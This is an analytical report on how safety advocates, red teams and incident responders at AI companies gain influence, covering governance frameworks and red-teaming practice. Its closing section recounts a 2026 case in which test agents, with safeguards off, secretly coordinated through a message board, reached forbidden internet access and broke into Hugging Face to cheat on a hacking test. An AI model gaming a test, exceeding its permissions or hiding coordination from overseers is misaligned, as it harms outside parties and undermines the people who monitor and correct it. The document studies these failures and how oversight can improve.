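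A more serious limit is that the study covers only the advocates' side of each argument. Duran and colleagues did not interview the managers and product teams the advocates were trying to persuade, or measure whether decisions changed, so their findings show only what advocates do and what they believe helps. The examples also come from everyday products, so they may be a poor guide to arguments about catastrophic risk at a frontier developer.

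### Fourteen strategies

Duran and colleagues identified fourteen strategies that advocates use against five obstacles. The simplest obstacle is that coworkers have never thought about the subject. Advocates respond by speaking up when a meeting touches on it, and by telling stories. One told other teams about an embarrassing failure at the company and how staff had dealt with it. Another, who grew up in East Africa, used that experience to point out cultural gaps that others had missed. Advocates also study their audience. If an executive cares most about customer feedback, they ask the person who usually presents it to present the advocates' findings too. One advocate showed executives a table with fifty rows, all red, in the "crawl, walk, run" format that managers use for stages of progress. When the executives asked how to get to "walk", the advocate had a timeline and a staffing request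 ready.

Other colleagues accept the general principle but don't see how it applies to their product. Advocates argue that users will prefer a product they can trust, or cite a company policy that already applies. They also build on what the team already believes. One team had decided not to run AI on confidential emails, and an advocate pointed out that this was already a responsible AI measure because it protected privacy. The team could then see the next request as an extension of what it was already doing.

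Product teams sometimes regard advocates as opponents, and four of the strategies deal with this:

- taking a partner's tone: one advocate told a new team, "I'm not here to block you";
- stressing shared goals, such as lasting relationships with customers;
- avoiding the term "responsible AI" and talking about good design for users;
- walking through a scenario: the team imagines three things going wrong over the next year and works out how to make them less likely.

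Avoiding the term works partly because an ethical objection can sound like an accusation. Duran and colleagues link this to what communication researchers call the "moral mum effect", employees' reluctance to voice ethical concerns. Junior staff find it especially hard to tell senior staff that a plan is unethical. The scenario exercise lets the team find the danger without anyone having to call the plan unethical.

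When nobody knows whether a product has a problem, advocates bring together people with different expertise and write a short document about the concern for that product. One advocate spent an afternoon writing one page for a team because the company's general guidance only led to more questions. A page or a few slides can also reach meetings the advocate doesn't attend, whereas the Columbia engineers' charts never reached meetings the engineers weren't in.

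When people agree that there is a problem but don't know how to solve it, advocates settle for a partial improvement and ask their networks for help. One advocate had helped build a community of interested staff across the company. When generative AI features began to ship, its members worked out the new review processes together.

### How much of this is relational?

Several of these strategies, such as the partner's tone and the choice of messenger, depend almost entirely on relational skill. Others require technical knowledge. A well-liked colleague without it could have shown executives the fifty red rows, but couldn't have explained why each was red or how many people it would take to change it. The advocate who praised the decision about confidential emails had to know how the product handled data.

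The study can't establish the proportions of relational and technical work, because it focused on communication and its interviews were about advocacy. Hours spent testing a model would hardly appear in them. The professions of the 22 advocates offer some evidence, though. Only three worked in engineering or data science and four in research, while ten worked in product management and four in user experience. Most therefore had to discuss engineering with engineers without being engineers themselves, which requires what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

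Separate fieldwork and interviews with 28 AI technologists suggest that these advocates also faced a stigma attached to responsible AI work itself. The stigma arose because technology companies prize technical, rational argument, while people who raise ethical concerns often rely on other kinds of evidence, which can make their work look less serious. The technologists used various ways of talking to manage this stigma.

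Safety staff can use numbers to make their case. One advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues presented safety goals as progress by showing how much the team had reduced a problem over time. But another advocate's manager wanted to know how much carbon a research proposal would remove from the air, which nobody could have calculated. Advocates who translate every concern into a metric may gain credibility but lose the concerns they can't measure. Translating concerns also takes time, which may offset some of the benefit of being taken seriously.

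Evidence from governments also suggests that technical knowledge brings influence. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how public bodies put responsible AI into practice. Technical teams often had authority over the measures meant to check them. In some cases developers defined the scope of audits and impact assessments, and people who knew the policy area had little say. When agencies invited wider discussion, technically confident participants tended to set the agenda. Nine of the studies came from Scandinavia and none concerned an AI company. The balance of influence could be different at a frontier developer, where nearly everyone involved in a decision may be technical.

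Product teams also have to learn enough to recognize a problem themselves. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. The educators described learning as happening between colleagues, for example when a team reflects on a product's possible effects or works out what a principle means in practice. Solyst and colleagues found a significant gap between this kind of learning and current training. The result fits Collins's view that people learn a field's judgement through conversation, although it comes from teachers, who may overrate the personal side of teaching.

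### The cost to the people who do it

Fourteen of the 22 advocates did this work even though it wasn't in their job descriptions. One found it taxing in three ways: the unpaid planning, the advocacy itself, and having requests for money and staff repeatedly refused. The refusals hurt this person's self-esteem, and several others also took setbacks personally because they had come to the work out of conviction. None of the 22 had formal training in negotiation. Training might make the work easier, but the disappointing trial with Boston anaesthesiologists suggests that a workshop alone may not help much.

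Personal experience can help an advocate, but others can also use it against them. Early in their career, the advocate who grew up in East Africa presented a fairness goal to an executive, with a business case about what customers wanted that their managers had helped them prepare. The executive kept returning to race and took the presentation as a claim that the technology was racist. Careful wording didn't prevent this, though the executive might have responded differently if someone more senior had presented the same slides.

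Tired advocates become selective about whom they work with. One decided to concentrate on colleagues who already cared, after finding it draining to work with those who didn't. That is a sensible way to protect one's health, but if many advocates do the same, the least interested teams will get the least scrutiny. A company that relies on volunteers may not notice, because the volunteers will still look busy. Some safety staff lose their jobs, as three researchers did when OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, but exhaustion probably affects far more people.

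One interviewee complained that executives declared their love of responsible AI but left it out of the objectives by which the company measured its staff. Speakers on a 2025 panel that the University of Notre Dame reported on similarly said that governance frameworks had spread faster than incentives and culture had changed. Some companies were experimenting with responsible AI goals in their leaders' performance targets. Such targets give executives a reason to listen even to an unpersuasive advocate, though executives may also learn to meet them without reducing the harm.

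### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

Many of these obstacles are long-standing. Duran and colleagues note that earlier research also found lack of support, departments working in isolation and poor incentives. That research includes a 2020 study in which Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Ruster's 2025 literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, still lists "power to act" and organizational culture among four common barriers.

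*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. These policies describe how the companies identify and manage catastrophic risks, and often who makes the decisions. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A safety employee can therefore point to a document that the company has a legal reason to follow.

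The three best-known frontier developers distribute these powers differently.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, which can act without the group | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Staff who draft and criticize the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is needed in special cases |
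| Google DeepMind | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" | Unclear | Unclear |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives its members a guaranteed hearing, so they don't need to know the right executive to get a report read. But the leadership can reject their advice or decide before they have given any. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, but because the board meets occasionally, it depends heavily on what others choose to tell it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the advisory group.

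One argument for letting company leadership keep the power to overrule a safety committee is that leadership answers for the whole company, while a committee that answers only for safety has little reason to consider the harm a false alarm could do. Giving the committee a veto would also make the choice of members more important, since an executive who couldn't overrule the committee could still appoint agreeable people to it. The recommendation to give it a veto would be more convincing with a rule on who appoints members and who can remove them.

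Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps make the decision and also oversees how the company applies its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs to the first line, which in risk management means the people who make decisions and own the risks, or the second line, which advises and challenges them. An officer in both lines has more power than an adviser, but may end up checking their own decisions.

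According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it goes ahead. Staff could therefore convince the company that the danger is too high and still not stop a release.

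The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An employee who wants a release stopped may first have to find out who can stop it, as the Columbia engineers had to find out who could authorize the photographs they wanted. Someone with good contacts will learn this faster than a newcomer.

### How outside raters score the companies

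Stelling and colleagues, for the research organization SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from established risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for writing down how they decide whether to go ahead, but they had written much less about who may argue against a decision. Seven scored 10% or lower for having a body that challenges management. The highest score on this was 50%, which OpenAI shared for its Safety Advisory Group. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero.

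A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest of the four areas that Stelling and colleagues examined. One explanation they offer is that AI companies could imitate the risk committees and internal auditors at banks and nuclear plants, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring some AI risks. If that explanation is right, the lack of decision rights is mostly the companies' choice.

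The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. Five companies appear in both exercises.

| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- |

Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. The differences among these three are small in the first column, and the raters assessed different things. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in their frameworks, and xAI did well on its written protection for staff who report violations. The institute's panel also considered research, news reports and company conduct. It found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a promise to protect staff who report problems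 does little if the company employs hardly anyone to find them.

Neither exercise measured how often safety staff got a decision changed. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do more or less than they publish. Anthropic's score appears to be based on the policy it used before a complete rewrite in February 2026. Missing survey responses also affect the grades. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

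### Can decision rights replace persuasion?

If an advocate has to find the right messenger, avoid certain words and wait for the right meeting before anyone will look at a risk, the company may have failed to require a review. The advocates gave some support to this view. One said that policies reduced the burden of arguing for the work, and another described a review committee whose minimum standard a product had to meet before it could ship.

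A compulsory review would remove much of the need for six of the fourteen strategies, which get colleagues to notice the subject and see that it applies to them. The other eight would probably still be needed. Duran and colleagues argue that a policy can state what a product must achieve but not how to achieve it in each case, so somebody still has to work that out with the team. However, they studied companies whose rules were only partly developed, and they expect the need for advocacy to shrink as product teams learn to handle risks themselves.

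Formal bodies can also have little effect. Gagua and colleagues found that an ethics board for AuroraAI, a Finnish government programme, brought different professions together and supported the use of anonymized data, but had limited influence because it was created late. Other boards lacked the authority or leaders' backing to turn advice into action. Audits and impact assessments sometimes became paperwork exercises. These measures worked better when they were part of daily routine, with clear roles and someone responsible for following up. Gagua and colleagues had to infer many of these causes from studies that did not state them, so the pattern is plausible but not proven.

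Safety staff may also have to argue for something that company policy once guaranteed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, on the grounds that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company later stated explicitly that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A safety employee who wanted such a pause could have argued under the old commitment that the company had to make one, but now has to convince its leaders that a pause is wise, and convince them again if they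 want to end it early.

Product teams have more reason to hide things from a person who can block their release than from one who can only advise. An advocate in the study by Duran and colleagues had heard colleagues say that "the RAI [responsible AI] people will not be happy" with a plan, and worried that the two sides were hiding from each other. Another advocate compared company policy to a hammer, and preferred to tap the nail lightly until it held and let the team do the rest. A safety officer with a veto doesn't have to persuade a team to stop, but still needs the team to show its work early enough to change it.

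## Which parts of red teaming depend on relationships?

A red team depends on the people whose system it attacks, who have to give it access, explain how the system works and later fix the problems it finds. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union, and companies now run similar exercises on generative AI. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. It reports that in most exercises, organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can reduce that behaviour.

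Inside a company, somebody also has to persuade an executive to back the exercise and a product team to act on the results. The table divides the work into six tasks and lists who would fail at each.

| Task | Newcomer with equal technical ability, no ties or rank | Trusted colleague with no technical knowledge | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a sponsor | Often fails | Can succeed if someone else explains the danger | Coordinator |
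| Agree the scope | Often fails, because the product team sets the limits | Fails to see which tests would matter | Coordinator, with testers' advice |
| Recruit specialists and contractors | Can hire contractors but struggles to attract busy specialists | Attracts people but can't judge their ability | Coordinator |
| Probe the system | Succeeds | Finds some ordinary problems and misses specialist ones | Tester |
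| Judge severity | Succeeds on technical facts but may lose the argument | Fails on specialist material | Tester and specialists |
| Get findings fixed | Often fails | Fails once the product team disputes a finding | Coordinator |

The coordinator, who organizes the exercise, does most of the relational work, while a tester can do much of the probing alone. In a small company one person may do both jobs, but a brilliant tester may be a poor coordinator. The coordinator still needs to be able to discuss the technical work fluently, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, because a product team will ask what a finding means.

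### Sponsors, and how military red teams fail

A task force looked at red teams inside and outside the US Department of Defense (DoD) for the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board's chairman, William Schneider, called the department's record "mixed at best" in his covering memorandum, and the task force listed typical causes of failure:

- capture: the bureaucracy absorbs the team, or the team tries to guess what its sponsor wants to hear;
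- distance from decisions: the team has no route to the people who decide, so they ignore it;
- too little contact with the "blue" team, the people whose work it is challenging, who then regard it as one more critic on the sidelines;
- lost trust: someone leaks the findings, and decision makers lose confidence in the process;
- a half-hearted effort: the team doesn't take the assignment seriously, and task force members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective.

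The remedies for capture and for too little contact conflict. A red team that talks to the developers every day learns more about the system but may become reluctant to embarrass them. The task force thought managing this tradeoff between independence and interaction was a large part of making a red team effective.

A red team can probe well and still have little influence, as one missile defence programme suggests. For about ten years, the programme asked small groups of young officers and civilians to find ways to defeat American missile defences. They had recent engineering degrees, but no special knowledge of the subject and no classified information about the defences. Using commercial software and electronics, they designed countermeasures and often built them, and several worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen projects, the task force couldn't tell whether they had had much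 effect on the missile defence programme.

The Navy's red team for its nuclear missile submarines had run since the early 1970s. It had stable funding, access to the details of the submarine programme and freedom to criticize, and it reported to a senior official outside the programme who could order changes. The contrast suggests that a red team needs access to someone with the power to act. However, the two programmes differed in many other ways, and the task force relied on its members' experience and on what the programmes told it. It did not compare them systematically.

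The task force used "top cover" to mean senior support that protects a red team's independence and gets its work taken seriously. A written charter and reporting line can provide part of this support, so top cover depends mostly on organizational standing, but someone has to secure the charter first. The task force also thought that an organization's culture might matter most, and observed that the organizations that most need red teams often have cultures hostile to them.

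AI red teams seem to face similar obstacles. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including testers, engineers and product managers. They concluded that organizational resistance and inertia made the work less effective, and that some risks to vulnerable users were discovered only after release. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red teaming experience, so they may not have known how much of their difficulty came from the organization rather than their own inexperience.

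### Who decides what counts as harm?

A sponsor can back an exercise and still prevent it from finding anything awkward. In 2002 the US military held a large exercise called Millennium Challenge, which it had described as an experiment that would give the opposing force some freedom to act. The Defense Science Board found that the way the organizers arranged events removed this freedom, and the opposing force's commander raised concerns. An AI product team could similarly limit a test to the features it already trusts. The coordinator needs enough knowledge to notice this and enough support to refuse.

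Microsoft's red team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards to how it might happen. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same model is more dangerous when it summarizes patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. A tester can't judge this risk from the model alone and has to find out how people will use the product. The team also works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories of harm it looks for.

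These definitions involve judgements about values as well as facts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, asks whose values companies use to decide what is harmful. It compares red teaming with the early years of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Platforms first gave this work to their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. The essay isn't based on a new study or inside information from Microsoft, and it says that outsiders know too little about commercial red teams to tell which harms those teams neglect.

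*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan et al., 2026), an interview study by researchers at IBM and two universities, shows how such neglect can arise. The 22 interviewees had worked with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for provoking harmful behaviour from language models. Twelve had created datasets and ten had reused other people's. Those who reused a dataset often inherited its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal activity, which seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another had worked on a dataset about social stigmas, and his team kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

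Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to public datasets than to work inside a frontier developer. But a choice about a public dataset can affect many later tests. In a company, before anyone writes a prompt, a coordinator could fill some of these gaps by asking people who know the product's users or bringing in members of the public.

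### Recruiting testers and looking after them

All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. Lack of contacts wasn't always the reason, since one had worked with biologists on drug discovery and another had an adviser trained in social science. One interviewee said that professionals would have to check the accuracy of an answer about making poison gas because a machine couldn't judge it reliably. A coordinator whom suitable professionals already know and trust to use their advice properly can probably recruit them faster than a stranger could.

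What red teamers can say also depends on the terms they work under. According to Gillespie and colleagues, employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or speak publicly about what they find. Companies also use contractors, online pieceworkers and volunteers, who have less protection. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, though most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety" (work against abuse on online services). The Defense Science Board warned that many talented people have the wrong temperament for red teaming, which is another reason a coordinator can't recruit from CVs alone.

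Testers may have to imagine themselves as a harasser or a child abuser and then read what the model produces. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this differs from moderating posts because the tester helps create the disturbing material. It cites research in which red teamers reported nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts, and in which those who were better at the work felt worse about themselves. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this distress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when they could communicate with her only by text, as most testers do with a chatbot.

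The risk may be greatest for people who test a model on prejudice against themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people probed AI systems for stereotypes about their own group, including stereotypes about attending a provincial Korean university. Their distress rose and their collective self-esteem, or regard for their own group, fell. Those who did better at the task also tended to suffer more psychological harm. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. The sample was small, but the findings give coordinators a reason to be careful about asking minority staff for examples that nobody else can think of.

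According to Pendse and colleagues, testers in the early Anthropic project described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) generally felt positive about the work. The organizers had interviewed people who had managed workers exposed to harmful content. They then gave testers specific warnings about what they might see and recommended well-being exercises. They also surveyed the people who reviewed the results, but they sent the survey through a shared chat channel and got only sporadic answers, so the reviewers who felt worst may not have replied.

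Pendse and colleagues looked for remedies in other jobs that expose people to distressing material. Actors who play violent characters talk about their roles afterwards and use small rituals to step out of them. A red team could hold similar conversations, and testers could keep a separate computer account for the personas they adopt. Social workers suffer less fatigue with a varied caseload, which suggests rotating testers between projects. Companies could also employ current or former red teamers part time to notice when a colleague is struggling. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on analogies with other jobs, and nobody seems to have tested in a trial whether they help red teamers.

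Whether testers use such support depends partly on whether they trust the coordinator. Nobody used the on-call therapists at a public red-teaming event in 2023, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma or fear for their jobs. Monitoring testers' moods could reveal more, but it can also turn into surveillance. A coordinator's rule that anyone may decline a topic is much more useful if the first person to invoke it gets equally good work the next week. The Navy solved the same problem by not punishing sailors for false alarms.

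### How bad is a finding?

Some questions of severity are technical, such as whether a model's instructions for something dangerous would work, which a specialist can judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an AI judge was good enough for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several red teaming operations, they needed specialists to assess material that neither they nor a model could evaluate.

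After the specialists have finished, someone still has to settle on a standard for judging prompts and responses that both testers and the product team will accept. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had moved abroad and was unsure whether to count prompts about cannabis as harmful, because the two countries' laws differed. Another removed about 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with their labels. Some weren't sure how to classify a response that answered a dangerous question with useless information. Microsoft's team adds that a harmful answer is probably worse if an ordinary user gets it by accident than if an attacker gets it on purpose.

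The person who decides how serious a red team's finding is may have an interest in the answer. In May 1942 the Japanese navy held a four-day war game to test its plans for the Battle of Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the main carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the reply was vague. Nobody prepared for that possibility, and it happened in the battle. Many officers were dissatisfied with the plan but didn't say so. The Defense Science Board included the game among its examples of unsuccessful red teaming. An AI developer can reduce this risk by agreeing on a severity scale before testing starts and letting someone who isn't responsible for the product decide the final score.

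### Getting findings fixed

Microsoft's AI red team, established in 2018, only identifies risks and leaves fixing them to product teams, which have the resources to do so. The testers therefore don't have to defend their own repairs, but every repair depends on another team's priorities. By October 2024, the red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what share of its findings the product teams fixed, and Gillespie and colleagues say this share is unclear for the industry as a whole.

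It is harder to convince a product team that a model's harmful answer is a real problem than to convince them of an ordinary security flaw. An engineer can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. A prompt that produces a harmful answer today may fail tomorrow, and often nobody knows why it worked. A team under pressure to launch can therefore dismiss the answer as a fluke. The tester can weaken this objection by running the prompt many times. If 30 out of 100 attempts produce the harmful answer, the team has to discuss how much harm is acceptable instead of whether the problem exists.

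Microsoft tested and repaired its Phi-3 language models in several rounds, which gave the red team repeated contact with the people making the fixes. Testers could check before release whether a repair had worked or had caused a new problem. The military task force had also wanted red and blue teams to treat an exercise as something both could gain from, and Duran and colleagues' advocates used a partner's tone for the same reason.

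Officials told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start before an organization has committed large sums to an idea and people have staked their egos and careers on it. But the board's task force warned that a heavy-handed red team can kill a promising idea if it arrives too early. A coordinator on good terms with the product team is more likely to hear about a new feature while it is still easy to change.

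### What does automation change?

AI models can now write test prompts, send them to another model and score the answers. Microsoft built a tool for this, PyRIT, after the growing number of AI products made fully manual testing impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "a major shift" from manual probing to red teaming supported by automation. But no leading developer, including OpenAI with its compulsory automated tests, seems to have published how much of its red teaming is automated. Machines probably account for a very high share of the prompts, since a machine can send thousands while a person writes one, but their share of the serious problems discovered could be quite different.

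Research publications give only indirect evidence. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual. The proportion reflects what researchers like to publish as well as what developers do, because a new automated method is easier to turn into a paper than a week of careful manual testing.

Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the human instructions matter when an AI does the probing. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI attacker, using the same method throughout, produced 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the harm either very broadly or very specifically led to more successful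 attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm led to fewer.

The finding about definitions is not a good enough reason for coordinators to leave them out. The researchers varied the harm and the level of detail directly, but examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts may explain part of the difference. An AI judge also decided which attacks succeeded, and more successes don't necessarily mean more important discoveries. Feffer and colleagues found similar patterns with a frontier model as attacker and target, so the results are less likely to have come from using a weak attacker. The person who writes the instructions still limits what an automated exercise can find, so people still need to negotiate its scope.

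Automation may even increase the human work of judging severity. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had run a competition with more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read. Suppose an AI judge flagged 1% of two million interactions for human review and each took five minutes. The 20,000 cases would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly 42 forty-hour weeks. A better judge would shorten the list, but the company would need specialists to establish that it was better. The reviewers would also see mostly the worst material, so automation could spare people from producing disturbing text while exposing a few of them to a higher concentration of it.

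Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that skilled testers still find things that machines miss, in which case the remaining human work would include more than scoping, severity and follow-up. People have to imagine kinds of harm for which no test exists yet, and judge how a reply might affect someone in distress or from another culture. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) draws its argument from content moderation, where automatic filters removed harmless pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Zhang and colleagues want tools that make testers more skilled, for instance by producing variations on a prompt that an expert has written. They acknowledge that automation is cheaper, covers more ground and spares people some distressing work.

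The case for human probing rests on weak evidence. Most of the people who make that case study red teaming or do it for a living, and none of these works compares skilled testers with a current automated system on the same model. Microsoft's account covers operations up to October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Machines are probably better than people at finding more examples of harms that somebody has already defined. The argument for human testers is stronger where nobody has yet worked out what to look for, although a capable model might also suggest new harms if asked.

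Developers could settle much of this by giving human testers and automated systems the same product and the same budget, then counting the serious problems that only one of them found. Until they do, a company that dismisses its testers to save money can't measure the risk it is taking. It may also lose its future coordinators, since people often learn which findings are worth arguing for by testing systems themselves. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), by the organizers of a workshop that year, proposes having human experts calibrate automated tests. This would also keep some of them in practice.

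## Why do warnings stall between detection and decision?

Red teams go looking for trouble, but many warnings arrive when nobody has planned for them, such as an alert at the weekend or an odd line in a log. Escalating such a warning takes up to six steps:

- notice: a person or a monitoring tool picks up something unusual;
- interpret: someone works out what it means and how bad it could get;
- report: that person passes it to colleagues who can do something about it;
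- convince: those colleagues accept that it matters;
- decide: someone with authority stops the work or lets it go on;
- tell outsiders: the company informs the people affected and any public body that ought to know.

Noticing and interpreting a problem are mostly technical. Reporting it and convincing others depend more on trust and standing, and deciding what to do depends on having the authority. It can be hard to tell afterwards which step failed, because the work continues whichever one fails.

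### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to reveal their full ability. Without being told to, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI gives the dates when its staff noticed that something was wrong.

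| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
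| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
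| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI made the link, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the on-call staff's advice.

By 27 June the responders knew about the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI's account leaves open whether the responders had not passed the information on or had passed it on in a form that made no impression.

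The response on 5 and 6 July seems to have been quick and technically competent. The responders closed the weaknesses and warned the vendor within about a day. But they fixed a software fault without changing the agents' behavior, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. If leaders had known that the agents were helping one another, they might have kept the tests off for longer.

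Outside accounts stress different failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes inadequate monitoring, which left the company unaware of the breach for a week. Forlini's criticism fits the days from 8 to 19 July well but fits 27 June badly, because the monitoring tool worked that day and the people who responded to it let the test continue.

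### Three possible causes

A rough decision rule helps to separate the explanations. Suppose an engineer on call thinks there is a probability *p* that an alert will lead to serious harm. The harm would cost *L*, and a pause, which would prevent it, costs *C*. Pausing is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

In a hypothetical case where a pause wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time and a breach would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 0.2%. The engineer should therefore stop the test even if 99 out of 100 such alerts are harmless.

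An engineer who misjudges severity underestimates *p* or *L*. A reluctant engineer may estimate both correctly but give *C* too much weight, perhaps because colleagues will blame whoever delayed their work, while the whole company would share the damage from a breach. If ownership is unclear, nobody makes the comparison, because each team assumes that another has done it.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that staff misjudged severity. The agents' task was to hack, so a scan of the network could have looked like part of the test. OpenAI also says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder would naturally ask what the agents had broken into, while someone who studies model behaviour might have been more alarmed that the agents had started to cooperate.

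OpenAI now plans to specify more precisely which teams must take part in a response, which hints at a problem with ownership. The governance framework it published in May already included a written process for incidents. But the planned change is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a company that has just had an embarrassing accident has reason to tighten everything, including arrangements that worked.

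Reluctance to interrupt work is the explanation with the least support. It could explain the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, but an honest belief that the danger was small or over would explain them equally well. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone asking for a halt and being refused, as the Columbia engineers were when they asked for photographs. All three alerts came at a weekend, one of them just after Independence Day, so senior colleagues may have been harder to reach. Stopping a test may also have been awkward in practice, since OpenAI is now building tools to do it quickly.

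These causes could have operated together, or different ones could have operated on different dates. The on-call log for 27 June might show what the staff thought the risk was, and other documents might show who the May team told and who approved the restart. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered 7 to 13 July, which is too late to answer these questions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes. According to Axios, several state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents, which may eventually give a better answer than the technical report does.

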